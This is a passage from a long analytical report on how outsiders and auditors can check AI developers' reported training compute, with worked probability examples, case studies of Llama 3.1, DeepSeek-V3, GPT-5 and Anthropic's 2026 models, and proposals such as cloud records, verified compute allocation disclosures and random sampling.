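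The most likely reason may be that the reported total covers more than the developer's own training. If the developer continued training another company's model, its total may include the original training. Erben and colleagues recommend counting both when deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. For example, 3.6×10^25 of the reported FLOP might come from the original model and only 4×10^24 from the developer's own work. That work would need 3.2 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation, which the fleet could easily supply.

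Distilled models can cause the same confusion. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reads the EU guidelines as including the original model's compute in the figure for a distilled version, although the guidelines' list of activities makes training a parent model optional. Developers who follow different readings could therefore report very different figures. A developer's combined total can also be too high if it uses one synthetic data set for several models and counts the compute used to generate that data in every report.

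A difference may also arise because the reviewer missed a rented cluster, or compared six months of capacity with a run that lasted nine. An EU notice may contain a forecast for a run that the developer later shortened. The FLOP count itself may be wrong, as in the Nvidia job where software inflated it about threefold. The developer might also misreport, either by exaggerating its compute to impress investors or by reporting its compute truthfully but leaving a data centre off its inventory. In the latter case, the accurate training report would show that the chip inventory is incomplete.

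### How likely is a flagged report to be false?

The answer depends on how many reports are false to begin with, which nobody knows for training compute. Suppose 2% are false, and the check flags 80% of false reports and 20% of honest ones. Among 1,000 reports:

- 20 are false, and the check flags 16 of them
- 980 are honest, and the check flags 196 of them

Of the 212 flagged reports, 16 are false and 196 are honest, so a flagged report has about a 7.5% chance of being false. That is almost four times the initial 2%, but more than nine in ten flagged developers have reported honestly. Of the 788 reports that pass, 4 are false, or about 0.5%.

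If 10% of reports were false, a flagged report would have a 31% chance of being false. If 2% were false, as in the original example, but the false alarm rate were 5% instead of 20%, the chance would be 25%. An 80% detection rate is optimistic for an outsider, given the limits on detection in large fleets. If false reports only list hours under the wrong heading, a comparison of totals flags them at the same rate as honest reports, so the chance that a report is false stays at 2% whether or not it is flagged.

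*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2022) compared seven models for predicting accounting fraud and found that even the best gave more than 100 false positives for every true one, whereas the example above has about 12. It concluded that all seven models were too costly for auditors to use, even among companies where misreporting was more likely. The newer models nearly doubled the success rate of the M-Score, a formula Beneish devised in the 1990s, but flagged many more honest companies, according to the Kelley School of Business.

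The harm from a false alarm depends on what the reviewer does next. If 20 large developers all reported honestly, a 20% false alarm rate would mean about four unnecessary inquiries per round. That is tolerable if an inquiry is a letter and a few days of work, but not if it is a public accusation or a fine.

Checking a second ratio before writing the letter can give the reviewer better evidence of whether a report is false. If the second ratio has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, a report that fails both checks has a 25% chance of being false. But two ratios that use the same fleet estimate are not independent, because both may fail if the reviewer has overestimated the fleet. In that case, the second failure adds little evidence that the report is false.

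The developer's response is usually better evidence. Suppose 10% of honest developers could not produce records that explain the difference, compared with 80% of those whose reports were false. If a developer failed to produce them, the probability that its report was false would rise from 7.5% to about 40%. That would justify a closer examination, though it would still be more likely that the developer was honest and had poor records.

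A flag therefore justifies asking the developer questions and requesting records. The reviewer should first ask about the counting rule, the dates of large runs and the definitions of research and inference, since the answers may resolve the difference with little work. The records to request depend on the developer's explanation: a contract for an unusual price, dated job records for an unreleased model, or saved weights for an abandoned run. Erben and colleagues note that Article 91 of the EU AI Act gives the regulator power to request such information. If part of the difference remains, the reviewer can list the unresolved discrepancies and estimate the error rate, as Dean and Larsen recommend for published compute disclosures.

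## What happened when outsiders compared the figures of real developers?

Outsiders have compared the training compute of models from Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic with each company's chips or spending. The figures differed in every comparison, by anywhere from a few percentage points to a factor of almost 300. Each difference has a plausible innocent explanation, though the public evidence doesn't always prove it.

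| Case | Training figure | Compared with | Difference | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8×10^25 FLOP in 30.84 million chip-hours | Stated utilisation of 38–43% | Implied utilisation is only 35% | Lost time and counting conventions |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million | An estimated $1.6 billion of servers | Almost 300-fold | The two amounts cover different chips, periods and work |
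| OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) | Probably less compute than GPT-4.5 | Research compute spending, up about 80% | At least 44% below the trend | More post-training on a smaller model |
| Anthropic's 2026 models | Mostly under 10^26 FLOP each | Nearly $10 billion of spending in one quarter | One such run needs only 1–2% of the quarter's chip-hours | Experiments, customers and other models |

### Meta's Llama 3.1 405B

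Meta released this model in July 2024 with unusually complete figures. Its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and 3.8×10^25 FLOP. The model card, a short document that accompanies the weights, gives 30.84 million H100-hours.

The FLOP figure matches the model's design, since 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.79×10^25. Anyone can count the parameters because the weights are public, but outsiders must rely on Meta for the number of tokens.

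The chip-hours fit less well. At the H100's 16-bit rated speed:

3.8×10^25 ÷ (30.84 million × 3,600 × 9.89×10^14) = 35%

Meta reported utilisation of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% on 16,384 chips when the model trained on very long texts. Most of the run probably resembled the 41% case, and at that rate the whole run would need only 26.0 million chip-hours. That leaves 4.8 million hours, or 16% of the total, unexplained.

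Lost time accounts for more than half of the gap. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and says effective training time stayed above 90%. Attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, may account for another part. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula leaves out some of attention's operations, which would add about 4% for a model of this shape reading texts of 8,192 tokens. Meta doesn't say whether its utilisation figures include them.

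| Calculation | Expected chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 3.8×10^25 FLOP at 41% utilisation | 26.0 million |
| The same, with 10% of the time lost | 28.9 million |
| The same, if utilisation includes attention but the FLOP total doesn't | 30.1 million |
| Meta's figure | 30.84 million |

The last 2% could be the slower long-text stage, or post-training if the model card includes it.

The same test gives stranger results for the two smaller Llama 3.1 models. The model card lists 7.0 million chip-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.46 million for the 8-billion-parameter one, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies utilisation of 25% and 14%. Attention is a larger share of the work in small models, but not by enough to explain such low figures. Meta published no utilisation figures for them, so an outsider can't tell whether the runs were inefficient or the hours include other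 work.

The model card also gives carbon emissions, but Meta almost certainly calculated them from the chip-hours and the chip's maximum power, because they come to about 290 tonnes per million chip-hours for all three models. The emissions therefore can't be used to check the hours, since any error in the hours would make the emissions wrong by the same percentage.

*Building Meta's GenAI Infrastructure*, a company post from March 2024, described two new clusters of 24,576 H100s each and said Meta would have computing power equivalent to nearly 600,000 H100s by the end of the year. On 16,384 chips, the run would have lasted about 78 days. In that time, it would have used a third of the two clusters' chip-hours, but only 2.7% of the planned year-end fleet's. The actual fleet was smaller during the run, so the run's share of it was somewhat higher.

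A run three times as large would have used about 8% of the planned fleet, which would hardly have looked suspicious at a company that used most of its chips for other things. The run's reported chip-hours set a much tighter limit. Even at 43% utilisation with no lost time, 30.84 million chip-hours could produce only 4.7×10^25 FLOP, about a quarter more than Meta reported. That limit holds only if Meta reported the hours correctly.

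### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training time on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
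| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's figures for V3 are consistent with one another. The model is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, and training it on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. That works out to about 343 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, almost exactly what Meta's chips averaged on Llama 3.1 405B. This is 35% of the chip's 16-bit rating, or 17% of its 8-bit rating; DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit numbers. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, pre-training would have taken 54 days, which is consistent with its statement that the stage took less than two months.

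One of these agreements is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek's total may not be an independent measurement. DeepSeek says each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly 2,664,000. The company probably multiplied a steady rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up metered hours. If so, the total leaves out any stoppages. Stoppages that took up 5% of the time would add about 140,000 chip-hours, or $280,000.

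The technical report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data from the $5.6 million. Many readers missed this and, in January 2025, compared the amount with American developers' whole budgets, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. It is fairer to compare the amount with the cost of training another single model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

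Other outsiders suspected that DeepSeek had far more hardware than it admitted. SemiAnalysis estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) that the company and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, with servers costing about $1.6 billion. That is 287 times the reported cost of the run, but the two amounts measure different things. If the servers last four years, the ratio is the product of three others:

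- chips: 50,000 ÷ 2,048 = 24
- time: 4 years ÷ 57 days = 26
- price: $0.91 per chip-hour to buy ÷ $2 to rent = 0.46

Only the first of these ratios could point to undeclared training, and it is too high. SemiAnalysis thought the fleet included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that most of the rest were H20s, which Nvidia had slowed to meet American export rules. An H20's rated 16-bit speed is only 15% of an H100's. If there were 30,000 H20s, the fleet was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, or 12 times the training cluster. Some of the H20s were still on order.

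Ordinary research explains only part of the remainder. If the run took the same share of research compute as final runs did at MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek's research would have used 12 to 23 million chip-hours, equivalent to 1,400 to 2,600 chips running for a year. DeepSeek also trained other models in 2024, and High-Flyer used some of the chips for trading. But no public record shows how they divided the fleet, and SemiAnalysis may have overestimated its size.

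In March 2025, DeepSeek reported that serving V3 and its reasoning model R1 had used an average of 1,814 H800s over one day. A year at that rate would take 15.9 million chip-hours, nearly six times as many as training V3 took.

A *Nature* paper on R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) then put the cost of turning V3 into a reasoning model at 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. Some news stories presented this as the full cost of R1, although R1 started from a version of V3 that had already cost more than $5 million. The paper also said that DeepSeek had used A100s, which neither total includes, for preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

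In December 2025, DeepSeek reported in its V3.2 paper that post-training had used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training. For the original V3, the figure was 0.2% by chip-hours. A reviewer who assumed the ratio had stayed the same would have underestimated it by a factor of more than 50, even though the same developer released both models within a year.

### OpenAI's GPT-5

OpenAI did not publish the training compute of GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, so outsiders had to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that the final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Meanwhile, OpenAI projected that its research compute spending would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to press reports. Later figures for 2025 also point to growth.

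Suppose a reviewer had expected the cost of OpenAI's flagship run to grow in line with research spending. Epoch AI uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for pre-training GPT-4.5, so the reviewer would have expected GPT-5 to cost about $360 million. If GPT-5 cost less than GPT-4.5, its cost was at least 44% below that estimate.

The $5 billion is based on the assumption that OpenAI was spreading one of its research costs over two years. If the period was four years, the 2024 total was $7 billion, the expected cost of GPT-5 was about $257 million, and the shortfall was at least 22%.

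Other trends would have predicted even more compute. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more compute for each whole-number generation of GPT. Across the industry, the training compute of the largest models was growing fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the two and a half years after GPT-4. Yet most of the best models released in that time used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. The models that used the most, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than their competitors.

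Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller run to a change in how OpenAI trained its models. Until recently, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. From about September 2024, new methods of training models to reason made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training matches an earlier one with $200 million and $2 million. These figures are illustrative, rest on limited data, and are not an estimate of GPT-5's cost.

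OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI also needed more high-quality training data for post-training, and it was under pressure because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. So the company may have spent more on experiments because it was learning how to make the final run smaller.

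Data that OpenAI released in November 2026 support the idea that post-training could outweigh a smaller pre-training run. They show each model's pre-training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text before post-training. 机器之心 compares these losses with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability. The reasoning model o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 versus 0.876) but a higher score (149 versus 137).

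More precise cost data would have made this false alarm more likely. Outsiders' estimates of a run's cost are uncertain by about a factor of two, so a cautious outsider might not have flagged a 44% shortfall, but an auditor with exact invoices would have had to investigate it. The expectation was wrong because it was based on the assumption that the relationship between research spending and final runs was stable, and exact invoices would not have corrected that assumption.

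Epoch AI notes that this comparison also depends on which compute is counted. If GPT-4.5 had generated training data for GPT-5, and GPT-5's total included the compute used to train GPT-4.5, GPT-5's total would have been larger than GPT-4.5's, not smaller.

Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. A larger training run could explain GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761, but so could better data or algorithms.

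### Anthropic in 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that he attributed the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms.

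Anthropic's compute bill was meanwhile growing very fast. Josh You of Epoch AI put it at $433 million for the whole of 2023, less than a twentieth of what the company spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The company's stock-market filings, and press reports based on them, give these amounts for 2026:

| Quarter of 2026 | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
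| First | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion | 71% |
| Second | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | 48% |
| Third | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | 58% |

Much of the third-quarter increase in Anthropic's spending was for short-term capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the cost of this capacity at $5 billion. Without it, the bill would have been $4.9 billion, less than the second quarter's total. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its operating loss that quarter mainly to this capacity. Spending rose by 77% in one quarter, but the number of chips probably rose by less because the short-term capacity was expensive.

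#### One run against one quarter

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation, or 156 million at the 18% that Reflection reported for Beam. The quarter's total chip-hours depend on the price per chip-hour. In the last row of the table, the $5 billion of short-term capacity is priced at $4.50 per chip-hour, the rate implied by Google's contract with SpaceX, and the rest at $1.60.

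| Assumed price per H100-hour | Chip-hours in the quarter | One run at 35% utilisation | One run at 18% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 6.6 billion | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| $2.50 | 4.0 billion | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| $1.60 and $4.50 | 4.2 billion | 1.9% | 3.7% |

At 35% utilisation, a run at the top of Kaplan's range would have taken only 1–2% of the quarter's chip-hours. The comparison supports his statement only weakly, because it could not have contradicted it. Anthropic also had enough capacity for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, which would have taken 6–10% of the chip-hours.

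Serving customers took less than a third of compute spending in the first half of the year. If that was still true in the third quarter, it explains only part of the other 98%, and at least $6.6 billion went to research. If final training runs took the same shares of research spending that Denain and Wu found at three other developers, they would have cost between $630 million and $1.5 billion. That would pay for 4×10^26 to 9×10^26 FLOP at $2 an hour and 35% utilisation.

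An outsider who assigned all of that to one flagship model would have overestimated its compute at least fourfold if the model was one of those under 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic was developing several models at once. The data that 机器之心 reproduces include two released models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and two internal ones, all dated August or September. Four runs of 10^26 FLOP each would reach the bottom of the expected range. This comparison is rough because some of the models may share pre-training, and a run can start long before the date on the chart.

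Experiments probably accounted for much of the rest, since more productive researchers can make use of more compute. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI's share is below 50% after accounting for the additional compute. This estimate is consistent with compute spending that grew much faster than the training runs, but it comes from an economic model, not from records of how the chips were used.

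The figures for the last quarter of 2026 may look even stranger. In late November, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Its commitments to cloud companies continue during the delay, so a reviewer could find a large compute bill for the quarter and no new pre-training run to match it.

#### Models the statement may leave out

Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models released this year, and he did not give a figure for each model. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who publishes his own estimates of training compute, replied to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. He thinks the statement is compatible with more than 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5 as well. The models below 10^26 FLOP would then include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. He guesses that Fable 5 used 3×10^26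 FLOP.

The statement also covers only released models, so it leaves out the three internal models of August, September and November, the strongest of which Anthropic already uses internally. It also leaves out the run planned for January, which Nesov guesses will use 1.5×10^27 FLOP.

The totals do include reinforcement learning. According to backslashN, an Anthropic employee confirmed on social media that they cover post-training. Otherwise, reinforcement learning would have been the easiest way to explain a large amount of missing compute. It is unclear whether the totals include the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU's rules require.

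#### Why the outside estimates were too high

Nesov's revision of his own estimate shows how such an error can arise. He had estimated model size from Anthropic's model prices, profit margin and chip utilisation, and then estimated training compute from model size. After Kaplan's statement, he changed several assumptions at once.

| Nesov's guess for Opus 4 models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
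| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Pre-training compute from these values | 3.0×10^26 FLOP | 7.3×10^25 FLOP |

The last row follows from the 6 × parameters × tokens formula. The number of tokens here is proportional to the number of parameters, so a model 31% smaller needs 52% less compute. Halving the tokens per parameter then halves the remaining compute. Moderate errors in two inputs therefore made the estimate four times too high. However, Nesov chose the new values to fit Kaplan's statement, so the lower figure does not confirm that statement.

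#### Reactions

One reader, backslashN, called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another reader concluded that covert projects would be easier and that a pause in development could not last as long.

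Nesov was less pessimistic, because the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

The disclosure also matters for California's law, which has a threshold of 10^26 operations. The law still covers Anthropic if the company has trained even one model above that threshold. But according to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the speed of its research.

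According to 机器之心, Anthropic has asked since June for the law's threshold to be lowered to 10^25 FLOP, which would bring more of its own models under the rules. This makes it less likely that the company would understate its compute to escape the law. Low compute totals for strong models do, however, support Kaplan's argument that developers should base limits on capability tests and other measures rather than on any single number from training. Possible motives don't show whether the totals are correct, and Anthropic has not published the chip-hours that outsiders would need to repeat the test they can run on Llama 3.1.

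## What could an auditor with access to the developer's records check?

An auditor with a developer's job records could run the Llama 3.1 test on any of its models and check whether the chip-hours are right. Most of the large errors in outsiders' calculations come from quantities that the developer knows. The developer can count its chips and meter their hours, its contracts contain the prices that Denain and Wu had to guess, and its speed logs can be used to calculate utilisation instead of assuming it. The purpose of each job is harder to establish, because the label still comes from the developer.

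### Testing the records against each other

The invented developer reported a final training run of 5×10^25 FLOP and recorded 40 million chip-hours for it, out of 876 million for the year. An auditor could test those figures in four steps:

1. Add up all logged jobs and idle time, and compare the total with the chip-hours that the cloud companies metered.
2. Multiply the metered hours by the contract price, and compare the result with invoices and bank payments.
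3. Multiply the run's chip-hours by the speed in its logs, and compare the result with the reported FLOP.
4. Take the saved weights of each model, and look for the jobs that produced them.

The auditor uses the first two steps to look for missing capacity, and the third can catch a wrong FLOP count. If the logs give an average of 430 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, the run took 6.2×10^25 FLOP. That is 24% more than the developer reported, but within the 30% error that the European Commission allows.

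The fourth step starts from the models instead of the log, so it can reveal a run that nobody logged. The auditor would find weights that don't match any job in the log.

Monthly data can help an auditor check whether chip-hours were classified correctly. In the earlier example, staff recorded 50 million chip-hours of training as inference, and the excess was too small to stand out reliably in the yearly total. But if the training run lasted two months, recorded inference would be 50 million chip-hours in each of those months instead of the usual 25 million. Chip-hours per customer answer would double and then fall back, a jump that a small, steady error would not produce, and the developer would have to explain it.

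### Cloud companies' records

A cloud company's records are better evidence than the developer's own, because the developer doesn't control them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, much as banks keep records on their customers and report suspicious payments. Cloud companies already hold much of the information an auditor would need, because they have to bill customers and keep the hardware working.

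| Record | Do cloud companies collect it? | What it can establish | Can the customer alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of chips and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute any one run could have used | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and network traffic of a cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work resembles training or inference | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
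| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | A closer estimate of the FLOP performed | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code, data and training settings | No, by design | Which model ran and for what purpose | The customer controls it |

Billing records are the simplest to use. They show a customer's total compute, which is an upper limit for any single run, even if the cloud company knows nothing about the work. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the European Commission's rated speed for the chip, 38,000 would be enough. Few customers rent even that many, so bills can rule out a run of this size for most of them. For a developer whose bill would cover dozens of such runs, the limit is too high to be useful, and the auditor needs evidence about the type of work.

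That evidence is less certain. Heim and colleagues cite software that was 95% accurate at telling apart AI workloads with ten different model designs, using technical data from servers. But researchers in such studies mostly ran the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so the software might do worse in a commercial data centre. Even with a 5% error rate, a regulator could receive many false reports. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare what their large jobs are for, that software check the declarations, and that staff follow up doubtful cases.

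An auditor can use power readings to check idle time, because servers draw considerably more power when they are working. The invented developer recorded 86 million idle chip-hours. If those chips had been working at full power, they would have used about 125 gigawatt-hours, a tenth of the most the fleet could use in a year. But power use doesn't rise in proportion to computation, so power readings are better for telling idle chips from busy ones than for measuring FLOP.

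Cloud companies are not always independent of their customers. Google runs its own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that in such cases both sides gain from rapid AI progress and have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licences for cloud companies. A utility's meter readings would also help an auditor, because the utility has less to gain from faster progress in a customer's models.

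Developers may also rent from several suppliers. Anthropic uses capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so no single supplier's records cover all the chips it uses. The auditor would need records from every supplier and a single method for converting the different chips into H100-equivalents.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the US government set minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for safety research. In November, the group, which forecasts AI development, followed this with a way to check such shares, using the audited reports on compute use that Lifland proposed. It calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development, needs this kind of check. Without it, a company could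 break the rules on chips that nobody was monitoring.

Under the disclosures Dean and Larsen describe, the developer would first log every job with its chip-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also identify the code and data, any jobs or AI agents the job started, and the agent that started it. For inference, it would give the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. An auditor could then follow synthetic data from the job that generated it to the training run that used it, which is impossible with totals alone.

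The developer would convert the chip-hours to a common unit, classify the jobs using both AI and human judgement, and estimate idle time. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. The developer would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects not classified as capabilities research. Finally, a third-party auditor would verify the disclosure.

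Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented allocation:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

These categories are poorly suited to checking reported training compute, because final training runs and experiments both count as capabilities research. A developer could report a run at half its true size without changing any number in the table. Anthropic's published estimate for one week in July has the same limitation. The auditor would have to use the log to add up the jobs behind each model.

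Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. They also think the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to get around it. They worry most that a company could run work on other companies' chips or report capabilities research under the wrong heading, and they recommend that each report explicitly deny both.

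### How large is a 6% error?

With additional measures, Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. How much compute that is depends on what the 6% is measured against. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, 6% of total compute is about 910 million chip-hours a year, enough for 11 runs of 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation. If the 6% applies only to capabilities research, and that research takes 64% of the total, the error is about 580 million chip-hours a year, enough for seven runs.

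Reporting every two weeks helps only with short runs. A 6% error on that fleet is about 104,000 H100-equivalents, which would take 32 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size spread evenly over more than 32 days would be within the error in every report.

The check is more useful for a smaller developer. For the invented one, 6% of the total is 53 million chip-hours, or 6.6×10^25 FLOP, so an audit with that accuracy could rule out an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 10^25 FLOP.

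An error of 6% is small enough for Dean and Larsen's purpose, which is to move compute away from capabilities research. In their second example, the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%, counting customer output that feeds into training. An error of six percentage points could not hide that 46-point drop. The same audit could confirm that a large developer had slowed its capabilities research but miss a training run above California's threshold.

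### Are totals and shares enough?

Some designers of verification systems for rival states think that aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP and the split between training and inference, reveal too little about whether a developer has followed the rules. They want evidence about individual jobs, such as sealed records of the data that passes between servers. An auditor could later ask to open randomly chosen records.

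They are right about rules that concern what a model can do or what data it learned from. A FLOP total doesn't show whether a developer tested its model for dangerous knowledge before release. The objection is weaker for rules that set quantities, such as the EU's threshold or a cap on capabilities research. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists the amount and allocation of compute among what can be verified now or in the near future.

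Totals can also help an auditor detect jobs that nobody recorded, which evidence about individual jobs would miss. Like Lifland, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two checks. Inspectors have to check that the declared uses of compute follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden data centres.

One of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues describe is close to analytical review. Trusted computers rerun some of the declared work to check that it gives the same results, and power meters or other sensors provide an estimate of the site's total computation. If the declared jobs add up to less than this total, some work may not have been declared. The expectation again depends on utilisation, and Baker and colleagues say that predicting the best utilisation and power use a given job can achieve is an open research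 problem.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar procedure. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips do, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this last step non-trivial. To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have to verify 99.5% of a year's chip-hours on a fleet like OpenAI's and 91% on the invented developer's fleet.

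#### Random samples

Random sampling can detect a large run with far fewer checks. Suppose the auditor picks chip-hours at random and examines the job behind each one. If an undeclared run took up a share p of the chip-hours, the chance that n samples include it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The next table applies this to a run of 10^26 FLOP on a fleet like OpenAI's, divided as in Dean and Larsen's example.

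| Where the auditor samples | Run's share of those chip-hours | Chance of finding it with 30 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet | 0.5% | 15% | About 570 |
| Serving customers, if staff recorded the run there | 2.8% | 57% | About 110 |
| Other research, if staff recorded the run there | 13% | 99% | About 20 |

To find the same run by comparing totals, an auditor would need metering accurate to 0.16%. Sampling requires a few hundred careful checks instead of that precision, but it works only if the run is in the log and the auditor recognises it as training.

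Sampling is more reliable and requires fewer samples when the auditor also has totals and shares. The auditor can compare the log with cloud bills to check whether the list being sampled is complete, and use monthly shares to decide where to look. If inference has grown faster than customer traffic, for example, the auditor can concentrate on inference and needs about a fifth as many samples. Dean and Larsen's 30 project descriptions would probably be enough for the smallest research category, but not for the whole fleet.

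New tools may make it easier to check individual jobs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into a chip and trained software to recognise declared idle time and inference. The software flagged almost all undeclared training and raised one false alarm in about nine hours of declared work. At that rate, separate sensors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an auditor of a large fleet would have to look for patterns across many chips. The software must also be trained on a trustworthy recording of the declared work.

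Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that an answer came from a particular model. Anthropic suggests these proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. In a compute audit, they could confirm that chips recorded as running inference had produced real answers, but they could not rule out that the chips had also done other work.

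### Who would do the audit?

The AI Futures Project lists several possible auditors, including independent firms with government certification, a government agency, staff from rival companies and whistleblowers. Giving a US agency the power to compel audits might require an act of Congress. Rivals would understand the records best, but they also have the most to gain from any trade secrets in them.

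*Verifying The Stack* (2026), by the professional services firm Alvarez & Marsal, proposes a permanent role for third-party overseers of AI deployment. The firm discloses that it helped build the system behind one of the oversight arrangements it cites, at the AI company G42. The paper leaves open how to accredit overseers, control their conflicts of interest, prevent a few firms from dominating the work and decide who is liable for mistakes. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies they audit normally pay them.

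The auditor's access matters as much as its identity. An auditor with the least access sees only public information or sends the company a list of questions. METR has had access to Anthropic's systems similar to an employee's. The AI Futures Project suggests placing auditors inside companies or letting them measure compute use directly. The four steps above require job logs, contracts and saved weights, so an auditor would need at least employee-level access to carry them out.

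#### Confidentiality

A complete job log would be valuable to a competitor because it would reveal which experiments a developer ran and how much it spent on each. Some customers' agreements also forbid the developer to keep their conversations. Dean and Larsen would leave these conversations out of the log, so the auditor would see only the model, the time and the amount of text.

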